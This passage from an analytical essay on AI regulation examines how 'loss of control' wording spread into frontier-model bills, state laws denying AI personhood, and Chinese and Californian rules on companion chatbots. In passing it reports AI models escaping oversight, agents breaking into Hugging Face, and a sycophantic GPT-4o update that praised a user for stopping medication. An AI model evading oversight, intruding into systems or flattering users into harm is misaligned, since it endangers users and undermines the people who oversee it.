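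Lawmakers copy much of that wording from existing laws. Once California had defined catastrophic risk, congressional staff could adapt a text that lawyers had already checked and companies already had to follow. A phrase about models "evading control" can therefore spread from one legislature to another without anyone else coming to believe that AI has a will.

It then matters more who writes the first draft, and some of those involved had strong views of AI. Bengio, who has compared superhuman AI to a competitor of humanity, chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU code. But he was one of several chairs, and their clause on loss of control describes what people would no longer be able to do rather than the nature of the machine.

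Advocacy groups also helped frame the debate. In September 2026, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to the Senate's leaders about that summer's incidents. It asked for mandatory safety standards, independent evaluations and freedom for states to pass stricter laws. The letter described AI models both as "escaping human oversight" and as products that endanger users, so the coalition apparently considered the two descriptions compatible.

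The clearest change after lobbying was on state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Americans for Responsible Innovation was running ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose such a ban. By December, none of the three main bills would override stronger state laws. Growing public concern or opposition from the states could also explain the change. The campaign was about who should make the rules, and its message would have been the same if everyone involved had thought of AI as software.

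AI companies also lobby, and Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation. Hashim and colleagues report that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". A company may sincerely want such standards and also want to help write them.

Competition with China has mostly discouraged regulation. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Trump administration moved away from President Biden's emphasis on safety and tried to win the AI race, especially against China, by removing rules it considered burdensome. This may help explain why California and the EU acted before Congress. It explains less well why American legislators now want rules on loss of control, unless they have come to think that an uncontrollable AI wouldn't help the United States win. The *Qiushi* essay could weaken the argument that only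 Americans would slow down, but legislators had started work on these bills long before it was published.

### What would prove that framing changed a rule

To prove that framing changed a rule, researchers would need to show that legislators who knew the same facts wrote a different rule because of how the system was described. An experiment could test part of this. Researchers could give legislative staff the same incident report, but call the system a rogue agent in some copies and a defective product in others, and ask which clauses they would put in a bill. If the first group chose shutdown powers and the second chose liability for defects, the description would be the likely reason. The participants would need to be real staff, because they know what a committee will accept and may be harder to sway than the public. Even then, their choices would affect a law only if they remained in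 the bill after months of bargaining.

SB 53 counts loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. The July FRONTIER text leaves out that condition, and drafts and emails could show why. If staff left it out after hearing testimony about rogue machines, with no new evidence about what models could do, that would be good evidence that framing mattered. If they did so after reading about Mythos's hacking abilities, the technology would be the better explanation. They might also have wanted regulators to hear about incidents before someone died.

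The "Super Intelligence" order comes closest to a natural experiment, because the name changed while the legal definition stayed the same. Comparing how agencies regulated the same systems before and after September 29, 2026 would not isolate the name's effect, because companies signed their safety commitments that same day and the summer's incidents were still in the news. Researchers could make a more convincing comparison by studying systems that neither the commitments nor the incidents involved, such as the programs agencies use to sort benefit claims. If officials began to treat those programs as more dangerous after the order, the new name would be a plausible cause.

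## Laws on AI personhood and human-like chatbots

The rules for frontier models deal with what a system can do, while other laws deal with whether an AI is a person or seems like one. Some of these laws settle whether an AI system can be a legal person, meaning something that can own property, make contracts and take part in lawsuits in its own name. Others restrict chatbots that users may come to treat as friends or partners.

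### Electronic persons

The best-known proposal to make machines legal persons came from the European Parliament in February 2017. The Parliament can't draft EU laws itself, so in *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) it asked the European Commission to study several ways of compensating people whom robots harm. One option was to give the most sophisticated autonomous robots a new legal status "in the long run", making them "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

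The resolution opens with Frankenstein's monster, the Golem and Čapek's robots, but its case for electronic persons doesn't depend on machines being alive. It defines a smart robot partly by the "absence of life in the biological sense" and describes a robot's autonomy as purely technological. It raises a practical problem about liability. If a robot learns from experience and makes its own decisions, an injured person may be unable to trace the harm to a manufacturer, owner or user who could have foreseen it, and would then go uncompensated.

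A robot has no money, so the new status would have compensated nobody by itself. The European Parliament listed it alongside compulsory insurance, like that for cars, and compensation funds. Another option would have limited the liability of manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who paid into a fund, so companies could have capped what they owed without making any robot a person. For the time being, the Parliament wanted responsibility to stay with humans. It also suggested that the more autonomous a robot was, the more responsible its trainer should be. Participants in the art experiment by Epstein and colleagues similarly held the technologist more responsible for an AI that acted independently.

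In April 2018, more than 150 specialists in robotics, law, medicine and ethics published an open letter to the European Commission opposing legal personhood for robots. They wrote that the European Parliament had overestimated even the most advanced robots, and that science fiction and sensational press reports had distorted its picture of them. They argued that if the law treated a robot like a human being, the robot would acquire human rights, such as a right to dignity or citizenship. They also rejected treating robots like companies, because a company has people who represent and direct it.

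The Commission never proposed the new status. In October 2020 the Parliament changed its position, stating in a resolution on liability that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. The EU instead revised its product liability rules in 2024 to cover software, including AI. The letter is a rare case of experts accusing a legislature of being misled by stories. The original resolution's reasoning gives the accusation only limited support, because legislators could have worried about who would pay for damage without being influenced by fiction.

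### State laws against AI personhood

Several American states have passed laws to rule out AI personhood. Idaho acted first, in 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. Its law, reproduced in Idaho Pressbooks' *Idaho Legislation*, denies personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects". The list suggests legislators were thinking at least as much about campaigns to give rights to rivers and animals as about AI. North Dakota passed a law on AI personhood in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Tennessee's governor signed another in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News-Tennessee-AI-Bills-Signed-April-2026* (2026).

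By June 2026, at least nine state legislatures had introduced or enacted laws denying AI consciousness, personhood or moral status, as The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reported. Oklahoma's House of Representatives had passed its bill 94 to 2. Ohio's bill is among the most detailed, but it was still in a House committee in August, according to the Ohio Senate's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*.

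The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient for all purposes under state law. No AI system could marry, own property or serve as a company director. The bill would make harm caused by an AI system "the responsibility of the owner or user who directed or employed the AI", even when somebody has misused the system. Developers and manufacturers would be liable if a defect in the design, construction or instructions caused the harm. An AI system couldn't itself be liable, and a company couldn't avoid liability just by calling its system "aligned".

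In the freight company example, this would help the vendor's lawyer at first, because the company used the agent and the office manager directed it. The company's lawyer would have to show that the missing confirmation step was a design defect. But the bill defines "owner" to include anyone who "creates, controls, deploys, operates" or otherwise has authority over a system, so the developer that created the model might count as an owner too. The lawyers could then argue over whether the developer had also "employed" the agent.

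The sponsors of these measures describe different fears. Cody Maynard, the Republican behind Oklahoma's bill, says in Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood* that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. He mentions people trying to marry AI companions and confusion about whether the systems are sentient. Fox News reports that Thaddeus Claggett, the Republican who introduced Ohio's, wants to keep humans in control and draw a clear line between a person and a program. Both men are reacting to machines that seem human, so these bills are better evidence of life-like AI's influence than anything in the frontier laws.

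Adrielle Camuel, a Kentucky Democrat, proposed legislation in September 2026 to confirm that AI is not a person and can't shield anyone from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility* (Buczek, 2026) describes the target as people who use AI to carry out crimes. A thief who orders an AI agent to steal would already have a poor defence. Liability is harder to establish when an agent commits a crime nobody wanted, because serious crimes usually require intention or recklessness, and denying that the agent is a person doesn't show that any human had either.

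Ohio's bill addresses both fears. Its clauses on marriage, property and directorships would stop AI from gaining rights, and its liability clauses would stop companies from blaming their products. The liability clauses don't need the bill's declaration about sentience, because owners, users and developers would owe the same compensation without it. The Canadian tribunal in the Air Canada case held the airline responsible for its chatbot without any such declaration.

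The Regulatory Review objects that these laws close the question permanently while research continues, and notes that Anthropic calls its own model's moral status "deeply uncertain". Legislatures can repeal these laws, so the question isn't closed permanently. But legislatures have no special knowledge of whether a program can feel, and a statutory declaration could make it harder to bring new evidence before a court.

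### Persons without minds

Corporations are legal persons, although nobody thinks that a corporation feels pain. Idaho's law states that it doesn't revoke the status of corporations and municipalities. Corporations have legal personhood because it is useful. A supplier can sign one contract with a company instead of hundreds with its shareholders, and can sue the company if it doesn't pay. A future legislature could decide for similar reasons that some AI systems should hold money and sign contracts, while still holding, as Ohio's bill does, that they feel nothing. Declaring AI nonsentient therefore doesn't rule out personhood, which is presumably why Ohio's bill prohibits AI personhood separately.

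Animals can feel, and many places have laws against cruelty to them, but those laws don't generally make them legal persons. Evidence that an AI system could suffer might likewise justify protecting it without letting it own a bank account.

In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) oppose both human-like and corporate-style personhood for AI. They argue that human-like rights require consciousness, which the architecture of current neural networks makes unlikely. Even a conscious AI, they say, might have the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, and this problem is worse for systems that work as swarms. They discuss corporate-style personhood separately, under the headings of losing control of AI and "machine corporations". Their concern about control is not surprising, since Aguirre's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns against uncontrollable AI. This concern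 is also more urgent than the one about consciousness, because a system that owned money could hire people and rent computers whether or not it was conscious.

The comparison with corporations also supports those who worry that developers would escape blame. Shareholders normally lose only what they invested when a company can't pay its debts. If an AI system were a legal person of this kind, its developer could give it very little money and leave accident victims to sue it. Courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil", making the owners of an abused company pay. Ohio's bill would allow this where someone had deliberately underfunded an AI subsidiary to avoid paying damages, which companies can already do with ordinary subsidiaries, without AI personhood. Supporters of AI personhood could reply that compulsory insurance, which the European Parliament suggested, would protect victims, but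 a legislature can require developers to buy insurance without making their products legal persons.

### Rules for chatbots that seem human

China and California have regulated life-like systems without deciding what those systems are. China's rules apply to services that simulate a person's character, ways of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other bodies issued the rules on April 10, 2026, and they took effect on July 15. The rules exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research unless they involve continuing emotional interaction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

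The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (SB 243, signed in October 2025) covers chatbots that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across several conversations. It excludes bots used only for customer service, as well as certain video-game characters and voice-controlled speakers. Neither the definition nor the exclusions mention sentience, so a company can't avoid the rules by proving that its chatbot isn't sentient.

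| | China's measures | California's SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom they bind | Service providers, and app stores that must check on them | Operators of companion chatbot platforms |
| Telling users that it is AI | Everyone, with prominent reminders for users who seem dependent | Everyone, if a reasonable person would be misled; known minors in every case |
| Reminders during long use | Every two hours, for everyone | Every three hours, for known minors |
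| Risk of suicide or self-harm | Intervene, and contact a guardian or emergency contact | Maintain and publish a protocol, including referral to crisis services |
| Minors | No virtual partners or relatives, and a guardian's consent for other services under age 14 | Reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions |
| Aims of the service | Must not include replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or causing dependence | No rule |
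| Enforcement | Suspension or closure of the service, and fines of up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) | Lawsuits by people whom a violation injures, for at least $1,000 per violation |

The rule on aims is the most intrusive for companies, because it covers what their designers are trying to achieve. According to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the Chinese measures, providers also may not flatter users so much that the users become dependent and their real relationships suffer. Providers must let users leave as soon as they ask, so a companion can't plead with them to stay. The government encourages companion services for old people, so it isn't hostile to the technology. Not every duty in the measures concerns emotional harm, since they also ban content that undermines the state or "socialist core values".

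The final Chinese rules are milder than the draft of December 2025. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) describes a draft that required a human to take over whenever a user clearly raised self-harm and forbade services from imitating an elderly user's relatives. The final rules omit both provisions. The draft also required companies to get each user's consent before training a model on their conversations, while the final version requires this only for sensitive personal information. Singer and Sheehan had expected regulators to soften the training rule because it would have made it harder for Chinese companies to compete with foreign ones.

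Deciding when a conversation becomes "emotional" is difficult, since people can confide even in an assistant meant for work. Singer and Sheehan report that Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps draft Chinese technical standards, has proposed applying the rules when a system meets two of three tests: it recognises the user's emotions, it adjusts its answers to them, and it has a structured empathetic style. An engineer could check all three without forming an opinion about the system's inner life.

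SB 243 also lost some of its strictest duties before it passed. The July 2025 version, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025), would have required operators to stop bots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to chat longer. The committee gave the example of a companion that sends "I miss you" to a user who has gone quiet. That version would also have required independent audits, and reminders for every user, not only known minors. TechNet and other trade groups opposed the bill, saying that its definition was too broad and that general-purpose chatbots posed less risk than realistic companion characters.

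Other states are following. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills introduced that year. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) reports that the governors of Oregon and Idaho signed chatbot bills in the spring. Idaho has now both denied that AI can be a person and regulated chatbots.

### Harm without misuse or misalignment

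Suppose a lonely man talks every night to a companion app that remembers his day and says it missed him, and he gradually stops seeing his friends. He hasn't used the app to hurt anyone, and the app has kept him talking, as its designers wanted. The harm depends on how the app seems to him. A version with the same knowledge but a flat, mechanical manner would probably not have had this effect. By contrast, the agents that broke into Hugging Face would have been just as dangerous without any personality.

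Helping this man requires changing the product, for instance by removing the pleading messages or making it easy to leave. Refusing malicious requests wouldn't help, because he makes none, and aligning the model with its developer's intentions wouldn't help if the developer intends to hold his attention. China's rule on aims therefore fits the problem better than most of what remains in SB 243.

The boundary isn't perfectly sharp. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o four days after release because the model had become too flattering. The California committee cites an exchange in which it praised a user who reported stopping medication. Apparently nobody at OpenAI wanted this, so it counts as misalignment under the broader definitions. A suicide protocol also requires developers to test how a model responds to someone in distress, which is work on model behaviour however one describes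 AI.

### The evidence behind the rules

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection relied heavily on individual cases. A 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after months of conversations with a Character.AI bot modelled on a television character. A man in Belgium died after a chatbot reportedly encouraged his suicidal thoughts. In Texas, the parents of an autistic 17-year-old alleged that a bot had encouraged him to harm himself and had responded to limits on his screen time by expressing sympathy with children who kill their parents.

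These cases justify an investigation and probably some precautions, but they can't show how often companions cause such harm. Several of the details come from lawsuits, and some people may turn to a chatbot because they are already in crisis. The committee also cited a survey of 1,000 ChatGPT users, in which the few who used it as a companion were lonelier and socialised less. Loneliness could lead to this kind of use, result from it, or both. The committee's figure of more than 20 million Character.AI users indicates how many people a real risk would affect, but it doesn't measure the size of that risk.

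The Florida case influenced China too. Singer and Sheehan found that Chinese policy discussions often cited it, although China had no comparably publicised case of its own. An important Chinese standards body listed dependence on human-like AI as a risk in September 2025. Chinese officials had also restricted children's video games for years, so they already had remedies such as time limits and a mode for minors. That history may explain the form of the rules better than any belief about AI minds does.

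### Does telling people it is a machine help?

Disclosure can change behaviour when the danger is deception. In a field experiment published in 2019, the marketing researcher Xueming Luo and colleagues had chatbots make sales calls to customers of a financial company. When the bot disclosed at the start that it was a machine, purchases fell by about 80 percent. A 2018 California law addresses this kind of problem by forbidding the use of bots to mislead people about what they are dealing with to sell something or influence a vote.

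SB 243 has a different purpose. The committee wrote that its concern was emotional entanglement, and that the bill was "not about tricking users into thinking a chatbot is human". It mentioned a woman who fell in love with ChatGPT after instructing it to act like a neglectful boyfriend, so she almost certainly knew it was a program. The *New York Times* article about the Florida boy, which the committee also cites, reported that he knew the bot wasn't a real person and that the app displayed a reminder above every chat. The Belgian man is a better example for supporters of disclosure, because he reportedly came to believe that the chatbot was real.

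Older research also gives reason for doubt. *All Too Human* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments from 1994 in which people were polite to computers and applied gender stereotypes to them, despite knowing that they were machines. In the ten-country study of human-like chatbots, most participants attributed some consciousness to the system even though the questions described it as a chatbot. But being polite to a computer is very different from depending on one, and neither the 1994 experiments nor the ten-country study tested whether repeated reminders weaken an attachment over months.

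The California committee cited no trial showing that reminders reduce dependence or self-harm, and the laws may not produce that evidence. From July 2027, operators in California must report how many times they referred users to crisis services. That number could rise because more people are in danger, more people use chatbots or the software has become better at recognising distress. A company could learn much more by showing reminders to a random half of its adult users and comparing how long they chat, how lonely they feel and how often they see other people. It should also vary the message, because California's notice to minors combines a suggestion to take a break with a statement that the chatbot isn't human, and the interruption might help even someone who always knew they were talking to a machine.
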